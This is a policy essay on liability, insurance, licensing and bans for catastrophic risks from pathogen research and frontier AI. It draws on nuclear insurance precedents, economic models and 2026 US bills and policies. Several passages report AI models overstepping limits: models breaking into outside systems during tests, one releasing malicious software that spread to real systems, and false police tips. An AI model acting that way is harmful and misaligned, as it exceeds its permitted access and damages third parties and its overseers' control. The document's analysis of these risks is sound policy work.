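Trout's 2025 article explains how a government might get developers to form such a mutual. The law would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The law would also forbid developers to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves, and no outsider would examine their work. The government would threaten that, if developers failed to organise a mutual, it would make commercial insurers form a pool, which would charge developers more. Developers employ nearly all the people who understand the risks, so they could lend the mutual some of their engineers.

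Trout has a professional interest in the idea. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

The nuclear industry offers a precedent for combining pooled insurance with self-inspection. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by utilities, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO raised them with the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

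Reddy, a commentator on AI policy, attributes INPO's creation partly to the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act, under which one operator's negligence could oblige all the others to pay. This was probably a minor motive. INPO was founded in 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, when the bill could not exceed $5 million per reactor. Operators had much more to fear from losing a plant or losing public support for nuclear power. Trout himself credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action.

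The mutual is also an inexact precedent because it is best known for insuring the utilities' own property, which they wanted to protect anyway. It is the only company that sells the on-site cover the NRC requires for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. Insurance for harm to the public comes mainly from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of commercial companies. An AI mutual would have to make its members pay for precautions that mostly protect other people, and those members would have an interest in keeping standards and premiums low. Trout would require the insurer to hold a high financial rating, which should discourage it from setting premiums too low for the risk.

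A mutual controlled by established companies might also set conditions that a new competitor could not meet, and a developer without cover could not legally operate. Trout has suggested regulating the premiums, but the government would also need to oversee who could join.

Companies might form a mutual without being ordered to if the law made them share losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for "shared residual liability", under which AI companies would share the cost of damages that one of them could not pay. This would resemble the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act and give the companies a reason to monitor one another.

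### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The United States has few enough reactors to supervise, yet enough to spread the cost of an accident. A $15 billion pool needs $158 million from each of 95 reactors, whereas six AI developers would each need to contribute $2.5 billion. The richest developers could afford that, but if a disaster bankrupted one of the six, or led governments to stop the work of several, the pool would lose much of its money when victims needed it.

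Reactors are also fairly similar, and they change slowly. The NRC has built 68 standardised risk models that cover every operating commercial reactor in the country. A plant runs for decades, so inspectors can learn from one year to the next and from one plant to another. AI developers, by contrast, replace their best models within months, and one model's safety record may be a poor guide to the safety of a successor with new abilities.

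Similarities between AI models may make pooling harder. Insurance works best when risks are similar enough to compare but unlikely to cause losses at the same time. A reactor accident usually affects one site, but if several AI developers use the same training methods, the same flaw could appear in all their models and lead to claims against every member of the pool at once.

Physics limits the damage a reactor can do. The Price-Anderson cap of $16.3 billion would cover more than a quarter of the $57 billion accident at the top of the NRC's range. A $200 billion cap would cover a fifth of a $1 trillion AI disaster and 2% of the $10 trillion loss in Weil's example of a million deaths. The further the harm exceeds the cap, the more the scheme depends on the government's fee rather than on arrangements the nuclear industry has tried.

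Nuclear law also applies to an event that instruments can detect. Many AI disasters would be just as easy to detect, but Trout's definition includes events that could easily have been catastrophic. Anthropic would probably argue that its models' break-ins were never close to catastrophic, and a critic might argue that only luck kept them small, so someone would need the authority to decide.

A related problem is that exclusive liability could weaken customers' incentive to be careful. Exclusive liability makes sense at a power plant because the operator controls the site. But a company that buys access to an AI model and connects it to a water system has made a dangerous choice of its own, and Trout's scheme would free it from liability if a critical event resulted. He expects customers' influence to shrink as AI systems become more autonomous. Until then, the law could preserve customers'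 incentive by letting the developer recover part of the damages from a careless customer, but this would bring back some of the litigation that exclusive liability is meant to avoid.

Some of these differences may matter less than they seem. Insurers in 1957 also faced a new technology with no useful accident record, and Trout argues that the Act is relevant to AI for that reason. But the nuclear scheme relied on government licensing from the beginning. A company cannot legally run a commercial reactor without a licence, and the NRC makes insurance a condition of holding one. American law does not require a licence to train a frontier model. To make Trout's scheme compulsory, the government would have to find out about large training runs before they began and stop any developer that had not paid.

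## The case for forbidding or licensing dangerous work in advance

Charges, lawsuits and insurance all leave the laboratory or company to decide whether to go ahead. Regulation takes some of that decision away from them. A ban forbids an activity outright, while a licensing system forbids it until an official approves it. Either could prevent a catastrophe whose damage nobody could have paid for, but only if the regulator knows which work to stop.

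### Courts or regulators

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability lets laboratories and companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they know more than officials do. A regulator who knows less will demand too much of some and too little of others. Virologists know their own laboratories better than any official does, but the danger from an altered virus also depends on how it would spread through a population. A government can also collect accident reports from every laboratory, while each laboratory sees mainly its own. Frontier AI developers have a larger advantage over officials, because they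 hold the records of how their models behave and employ most of the people who understand those models.

That knowledge protects the public only if developers have a reason to use it, and a company that could never pay for the harm has too little reason. The laboratory in an earlier example had $1 billion in assets and would not spend $5 million to halve the chance of a trillion-dollar accident. A rule could require the measure, and the laboratory would then need only the $5 million to carry it out, rather than $1 trillion to pay for the accident.

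Regulation also works where those who cause harm would probably escape liability, because an inspector who finds a leaking drain does not have to prove who suffered from it. Most of the farmers around Pirbright lost in court because of the kind of loss they had suffered, and victims of a terrorist attack might never learn whose research had helped the attackers.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts cost money only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to check everyone all the time. Suppose supervision costs $1 million a year at each of 100 sites, which together have a 1-in-100 chance of a serious accident each year, and supervision halves that chance. Preventing one accident then costs $20 billion on average. That would be far too much to spend on preventing an accident like Pirbright's, but well worth spending to prevent one that did $1 trillion of harm.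 Supervising a handful of frontier AI developers should cost less than supervising every biology laboratory, even if each developer needs far more attention.

For catastrophes, two of the four tests clearly favour regulation, and a third does so once the harm is large enough. Only the knowledge test favours liability, and it does so much more strongly for AI than for pathogens. The working-paper version, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

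A companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because each makes up for some of the other's failings. But the larger the harm, the less liability can do to correct a regulator's mistakes, because the responsible party can pay a smaller share of the damages. Suppose a laboratory meets every official standard but knows of a cracked pipe that inspectors have missed. Repairing it would cost $2 million and reduce expected harm by $10 million. If the laboratory could pay half the damages from a leak, the repair would reduce its expected payments by $5 million, so it would fix the pipe. If it could pay only a thousandth, the repair would save it only $10,000, so it would leave the pipe cracked.

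### When a limit works better than a charge

Shavell's comparison does not settle the choice between regulation and a charge paid in advance, because the charge doesn't depend on what the laboratory could pay after an accident. The classic analysis of that choice is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which examines when a government should set a price and when it should order a fixed amount.

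Let q be the amount of something desirable, such as clean air or safety, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). If the government knows both functions, it can find the amount at which one more unit costs exactly what it is worth. It can then get the same result by ordering that amount or by offering producers a price equal to that unit's value.

The two methods differ when the government is unsure of the cost. With a fixed price, producers supply less safety if it turns out to be expensive and more if it is cheap. An order makes the amount of safety certain, but it may cost far more than expected. Weitzman derived a formula for the average advantage of the price:

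Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of one more unit of safety, C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as safety increases, and B″ is the rate at which the value of one more unit changes. B″ is negative because extra safety is worth less the more of it there already is. The limit does better whenever the value of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises.

Suppose the cost of one more unit might be $4 million above or below the estimate, and each further unit costs $2 million more than the last. If each further unit is worth $1 million less than the last, setting a price gives an average net benefit $2 million higher than setting a limit. If each is worth $6 million less, the limit gives an average net benefit $8 million higher than the price.

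The value of extra units falls quickly where there is a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for aircraft would be a poor way to run the rescue, because the number that would arrive is uncertain.

Dangerous pathogen research does not obviously have such a threshold. If each experiment carries a separate one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar accident, the tenth experiment adds the same $1 million of expected harm as the first. B″ is then close to zero, which favours a charge. A larger possible catastrophe raises the appropriate charge but is not by itself a reason to prefer a limit.

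The case for limiting pathogen work is more practical. Weitzman notes that officials may be unable to measure how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine but can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, nobody can measure a laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic, but an inspector can find out whether it has done a forbidden experiment. But Weitzman also points out that choosing the right limit takes, in principle, exactly the same information as choosing the right price.

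A threshold is more plausible with AI, because some people expect the danger to rise sharply once AI models can improve their successors without human help. If they are right, a charge that lets developers go slightly too far could be a terrible mistake. A charge is also most useful when there are many independent producers, because those who can provide safety cheaply then provide more of it. A few companies with similar technology would gain less from that flexibility than hundreds of different laboratories.

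Later work has strengthened the case for limits when knowledge is poor. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, found that for climate policy the best system of permits outperforms the best tax whenever nobody knows how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises. Nobody knows how steeply the cost of making AI safer rises either. But permits allow some emissions, so Hill's result supports a ban only if the right amount of the activity is close to zero.

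### The American policy of July 2026

The United States has banned some federally funded pathogen research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, carries out a 2025 executive order and replaces a 2024 policy along with earlier rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The 2012 and 2014 rules covered "dual use" research, which produces knowledge that others could use to do harm. The 2017 guidance covered work on potential pandemic pathogens, which are transmissible, virulent agents to which people have little immunity. It followed the funding pause that began in 2014, after some scientists had called for a moratorium, citing estimates of laboratory accidents. The new policy moves away from lists of named pathogens and covers experiments on any biological agent based on what the experiments might produce.

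Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
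- changing which species or tissues the agent can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses affecting an important farm product. Federal agencies may not fund work that meets both conditions. A footnote extends the first outcome to the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

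A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts believe has a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of these outcomes. Work does not count if such an outcome is technically possible but very unlikely. Agencies can fund research in this category only after a single independent body has reviewed it.

The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. An official at the university or institute then certifies the application, under penalty of law. If the scientist thinks the work may qualify, an internal panel of at least five experts helps prepare a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, the panel and the scientist write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research,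 not just make such research safer.

The review body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members include government officials and outside specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and none may have a conflict of interest. The funding agency makes the final decision. At Pirbright, one ministry both licensed the work and paid for much of it. The American policy separates the reviewers from the laboratory but only partly from the funders, because the funding agencies set up the review body.

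### Audits, the 24-hour rule and penalties

Most proposals will come with a statement that the policy does not apply. The review body may check a random sample of up to 25% of these statements each year. A scientist whose project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Future grants will also describe compliance as material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which a recipient that lies to obtain public money can owe up to three times the government's loss.

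These penalties are large compared with the £5,000 maximum fine at Pirbright. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences funding would lose $1 billion if it were excluded for five years. If agencies checked a quarter of all negative statements and always detected a false one, a university that lied would face an expected loss of $250 million. But the size of the loss depends on the university's federal funding, not on the danger of the experiment. A small institute doing the riskiest work in the country might have the least to lose, and the policy leaves most privately funded and foreign research to voluntary restraint.

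The reporting rule could also discourage scientists from reporting. They can be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous work as well as for hiding it, so someone who realises after a month that an experiment should have been reported might decide that staying silent is safer than explaining the delay. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent honest reports from raising insurance premiums for much the same reason.

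The policy gave agencies until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own panels and training, and agencies have until then to put the new terms into contracts and grants. Until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, the 2025 order still suspends federally funded work that might qualify. A scientist with a harmless but borderline project may therefore have had to wait well over a year.

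### Fears of lost research

The health department praised the policy, but many microbiologists were less happy with it. ASM, the main American society for microbiology, warned that the policy's broad categories could make the country less able to handle infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to bring other countries up to American standards. He said the government should invest in facilities and training within the United States instead of risking the loss of research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

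The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long criticised experiments that make viruses more transmissible, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine, which changes the species it can infect. They also grow bacteria that resist a new drug to learn how resistance develops. The policy covers such work if it "could result" in serious consequences for society, a phrase that can be read broadly or narrowly. A nervous university might decide that almost everything is covered, while an ambitious scientist could declare almost nothing and face at most a one-in-four chance of a check.

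Reviewers may also lean towards caution, because they will be blamed if an experiment they approve causes an outbreak, but nobody will notice if one they refuse would have led to a vaccine. This does not mean they will usually be wrong, since scientists who want funding have the opposite bias.

### What a ban does to the trade-off

Under the charge that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed, a panel could still fund a dangerous experiment if the science was worth more than the experiment's cost plus its expected harm. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million, carries an expected harm of $1 million, and should produce knowledge worth $10 million. With the charge, the experiment goes ahead and society can expect to gain $8 million, which it would lose under a ban.

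If the expected harm were $100 million, a charge would stop the experiment, just as a ban would. The two policies therefore differ only for research that is very dangerous but even more valuable. The July policy is based on the judgement that there are "clear cases" in which the benefits never outweigh the risks. If that is true of everything it forbids, society loses nothing from the ban and nobody has to calculate a charge.

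Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a ban. Suppose an assessor thinks the expected harm is equally likely to be $1 million or $100 million. The right charge is the average, about $50 million, and no panel would pay that for knowledge worth $10 million. A ban does better only if the assessor would set the charge too low. Supporters of a ban could reasonably fear that political pressure would reduce the charge and that the estimate would leave out the worst possibilities.

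A ban also has very different effects on similar experiments near its boundary. An experiment just inside the forbidden category gets no federal money, however valuable it is. Researchers whose experiment falls just outside pay nothing for the remaining risk, so they have little financial reason to reduce it further, although the review body can require changes if the work counts as potentially dangerous.

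Under the policy, officials still compare benefits with risks, but case by case and without a common measure. According to a footnote, the possible benefits of research towards vaccines and treatments should be weighed against its possible harm. Agencies can also ask for a faster review in a public health emergency, or for work critical to national security, if the benefits exceed the risks.

### State laws on frontier AI

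Three states have passed laws that mainly make frontier developers disclose what they are doing, without requiring permission to train or release a model.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks, but have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin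 in 2028.

The audits are the largest difference between the laws. Outsiders can read a company's promises in its published framework, but only someone with access to the company can check whether it keeps them. New York's shorter deadline matters too, because the malicious software that an Anthropic model published during a test reached 15 real systems within about an hour. A report within 72 hours would still come far too late to contain an incident like that, but it would help other developers look for the same mistake.

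The fines are small, at most $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is therefore a thousandth of that damage threshold, and a millionth of a trillion-dollar loss. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example, which would lose $2 billion in sales by delaying a model for a month, would make $1 million in sales in about 22 minutes.

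This comparison is slightly unfair, because the fines are for failing to publish or report, and victims can still sue over the harm. A company has little reason to risk $1 million and its reputation to avoid writing a document. But the fines would not be enough to make it accept a costly delay, which disclosure laws do not require. In Shavell's terms, these laws address the regulator's lack of knowledge but do much less about the company's inability to pay.

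### Proposals for federal approval or a ban

Federal policy in 2026 relied mostly on cooperation. An executive order in June created a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). In September, six companies signed a White House accord with voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

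In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stronger measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with it. Compliance would include giving officials detailed information about how the system works. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a developer that gained $2 billion a month from early release would pay about $30 million a month, so the ban would need stronger enforcement.

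A year later the two senators pressed for a vote, citing the recent break-ins by AI models and arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want national standards so that rules don't vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding sharing mainly for development or evaluation. Any duty that began only at deployment would have come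 too late for the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

Other proposals would let officials stop a model. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House bill would require companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A shutdown order limits the damage from a model already running, so it works best when people notice a failure early. It would do little if thieves had already copied the model's weights.

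Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This version fits Weitzman's argument more closely, because it forbids the step at which the danger might rise suddenly and leaves the rest of the industry alone. It would still be hard to draft, since developers already use AI for much of their research and no obvious line separates help from self-improvement.

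### Anthropic's call for mandatory checks

Some developers have themselves asked for compulsory rules. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reported that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

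The word "imminent" could exclude the risks that are hardest to internalise. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people over the next few years would cause an expected 1,000 deaths, twenty times the number in the draft. A judge might well decide that such an unlikely and distant disaster was not imminent.

At the end of November the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explained that companies would assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or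 licensed testers would examine each model. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.

This is close to a licensing system. Unlike the October draft, as reported, it would cover models before their release, when Kierans and colleagues think much of the danger begins. In Shavell's comparison, developers' greater knowledge of the risks favours liability over regulation. Resident evaluators would reduce that advantage because they would have roughly an employee's access. Officials would still have to decide what risk is unacceptable, and a developer that disagreed could challenge their estimate.

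The speed limit would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei suggested that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

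The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests why a company might want the law to bind it. A developer that waits alone may lose customers and its lead to rivals. If every developer has to wait, nobody gains on the others, so each loses less from the same delay. A charge can produce some of this effect if every developer pays it, but a company confident of winning the race might pay and carry on. Amodei argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are.

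He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that let it continue, and established companies can usually afford testers and evaluators more easily than new competitors can. Still, asking for a power that could block its own training is a serious step for a company.

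Amodei wants these rules in addition to liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly remain free to set stricter rules. He disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz, a commentator who considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, supports him on these points. But Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is the negligence standard that Weil and Trout want to replace. If regulators approved a dangerous model and its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the victims would bear the loss unless the government compensated them.

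Congress may consider these ideas soon because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

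## The case that existing law and professional care are enough

Many people who would have to pay these charges or obey these rules see no need for either. Scientists who defend research on dangerous pathogens point to the precautions laboratories already take. Officials and companies who oppose new AI laws argue that courts can already make a developer pay for the harm it does. Both groups also warn that fear of the cost could stop work that benefits everyone.

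### Containment and professional norms

High-containment laboratories use several barriers, so that nothing escapes if one of them fails. Air flows inwards and leaves through filters, staff wear protective equipment, and waste is treated before it leaves the building. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 uses, all three will fail together only once in a million uses.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, led one of the two teams whose H5N1 papers appeared in 2012. He worked at "enhanced" biosafety level 3, one step below the highest level. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that Fouchier's institution had approved the work. Some experts considered his precautions, which included vaccinating the staff against H5N1, equivalent to level 4. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, concluded that the scientists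 had worked "under the safest and most secure conditions". Fouchier himself published a very low estimate of the chance of an accident. Requiring level 4 would also have made the research slower and more expensive, and many scientists in poorer countries could not have done it.

Scientists can also restrain themselves without a law. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped gain-of-function experiments from January 2012 to February 2013 while the dispute continued. When the United States announced its new policy in 2026, the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran argued that existing safeguards supported safe science. Before creating another oversight committee, she said, the government should explain "what specific gap it fills", according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

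Supporters of the H5N1 work expected it to help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines against them. Other benefits are harder to foresee. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) point out in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* that basic research on coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s made it possible to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

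The vaccine example is a strong argument for funding basic research, but a much weaker one for experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Casadevall and colleagues describe the disputed experiments as a very small fraction of biology. Restricting only those experiments would therefore leave most research unaffected, though a badly drafted rule could restrict other work too.

Layered containment also depends on the barriers failing independently. If one fault, such as a power cut or a mistake in training, disables all three barriers once in 10,000 uses, a complete failure is about 100 times as likely as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. At Pirbright, the licensing official trusted the last chemical treatment when an earlier stage was out of service. The American funding pause of 2014 followed accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in the government's own laboratories.

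Professional norms can improve. At a workshop in 2023, scientists on both sides of the dispute agreed that common standards, better training and better reporting would make laboratories safer. But a profession judges its members mainly by what their colleagues do, so a laboratory that follows normal practice has little reason to buy an unusually expensive precaution, even if outsiders would gain far more than it costs.

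### Benefits that go to outsiders

Both groups can argue that a company may do too little research if it must pay for all the harm it does, because some of the benefits go to outsiders.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

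Let B be the total value of a project, s the share that the company keeps, C the cost of the work and H the expected harm to others. Society gains if B is larger than C + H. A company that pays for all the harm gains only if sB is larger than C + H. It will therefore abandon every worthwhile project for which

sB < C + H < B

Suppose a project is worth $100 million to society, so that at Nordhaus's average the company keeps $2.2 million. The ordinary method costs $1 million and carries an expected harm of $3 million. A safer method costs $200,000 more and halves the expected harm. The company's expected profit depends on the rule:

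| Rule | Ordinary method | Safer method | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1.2 million | $1 million | Ordinary method |
| Strict liability | −$1.8 million | −$0.5 million | Abandons the project |
| Negligence, if reasonable care requires the safer method | −$1.8 million | $1 million | Safer method |
| Strict liability and a $1 million grant | −$0.8 million | $0.5 million | Safer method |

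Under strict liability on its own, society loses a project with a net value of more than $97 million. A negligence rule avoids this loss because a company that takes reasonable care does not have to pay for any remaining harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI partly for this reason. He argues that general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who never pay the developer.

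He also thinks strict liability would change what a model does for its users. A developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses medical information may train its model to refuse ordinary questions about safe doses. If it has to pay for every reasonable but mistaken diagnosis, it may not offer medical advice at all. Similarly, fear of lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the market recovered after legislation shielded the manufacturers.

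The usual reply is that society already rewards these benefits through public grants, which pay scientists for knowledge they cannot sell, and patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly. But patents existed throughout the period Nordhaus studied, so his estimate that innovators kept 2.2% of the benefits already includes the effect of patents. For AI, the scale of investment is more telling. Large American technology companies were on course to spend over $700 billion in 2026, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, so the industry does not seem to lack incentives, although particular uses of AI may.

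Freedom from liability is also a poorly targeted reward, because it gives nobody a reason to choose a safer method. In the table, the company with no liability chooses the ordinary method to save $200,000, although the safer one would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm. A grant combined with strict liability makes the project worthwhile, and the company still chooses the safer method. Shavell and Weil both prefer this combination.

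Ramakrishnan answers that a general grant would not solve the problem of overcautious models. Suppose answering questions about doses is worth $10 million to patients, earns the developer $200,000 and causes $1 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would block the answers even with a large grant, because it would receive the grant either way. Only a subsidy for giving those particular answers would help, and he doubts that any government could design thousands of such subsidies well.

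This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday harms, but it applies much less to catastrophes, because every row of the table assumes the company could pay for the harm. If it could pay only a thousandth of it, its expected bill for using the ordinary method would be $3,000, and it would choose that method under all four rules. In a theoretical study of AI-powered products, Chen and colleagues found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even if it reduces research. They also found that regulation can work better than liability for extreme risks.

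### The American government's position

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration made existing liability law its main answer to fears about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also preferred existing law to new rules. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

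Bessent opposed protecting the AI industry from lawsuits. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him accusing AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". Bessent also held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to".

His refusal, if credible, could make developers more careful by removing the expectation of a government rescue, which Trout lists among the reasons a company might take too little care. But lawsuits do least to prevent the kind of risk in Bessent's example, a 10% chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

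On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026) had explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no single federal law was aimed specifically at frontier developers.

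The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that federal agencies published for preparing for and responding to incidents. In mid-November the task force changed its approach. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, the task force urged agencies to limit, for 12 months, regulatory penalties on companies that reported critical incidents, because fear of penalties might discourage them from sharing information.

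Ramakrishnan had predicted a similar conflict between punishing harm and learning about it. The November recommendation would ease it only partly, because agencies can promise not to penalise a company that reports an incident but presumably cannot stop a victim from using the report in court.

Some supporters of liability reject the choice the administration presents between lawsuits and rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but sees no reason for this to rule out regulation. Regulations and industry standards also strongly influence what courts decide, as an essay on the legal site Lawfare points out. If no agency has said which tests a developer should run, a jury has less to measure the developer's conduct against.

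### What a victim would have to prove

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no American law exempts software from tort liability. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain that developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A developer with weaker safety practices than its leading competitors is more likely to lose in court. Each state has its own tort law, so one model could expose its developer to many different sets of rules.

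To win a negligence case, a victim normally has to prove four things:

- the developer owed the victim a duty of care
- it failed to take reasonable care
- this failure caused the harm, and the link was not too remote
- the victim suffered a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation

The security company that an Anthropic model broke into during a test could probably prove the second and third from Anthropic's own account of what went wrong. The first and fourth would be harder to prove. American negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the cost of investigating an intrusion might not count. Most of the farmers near Pirbright lost their claims for a similar reason.

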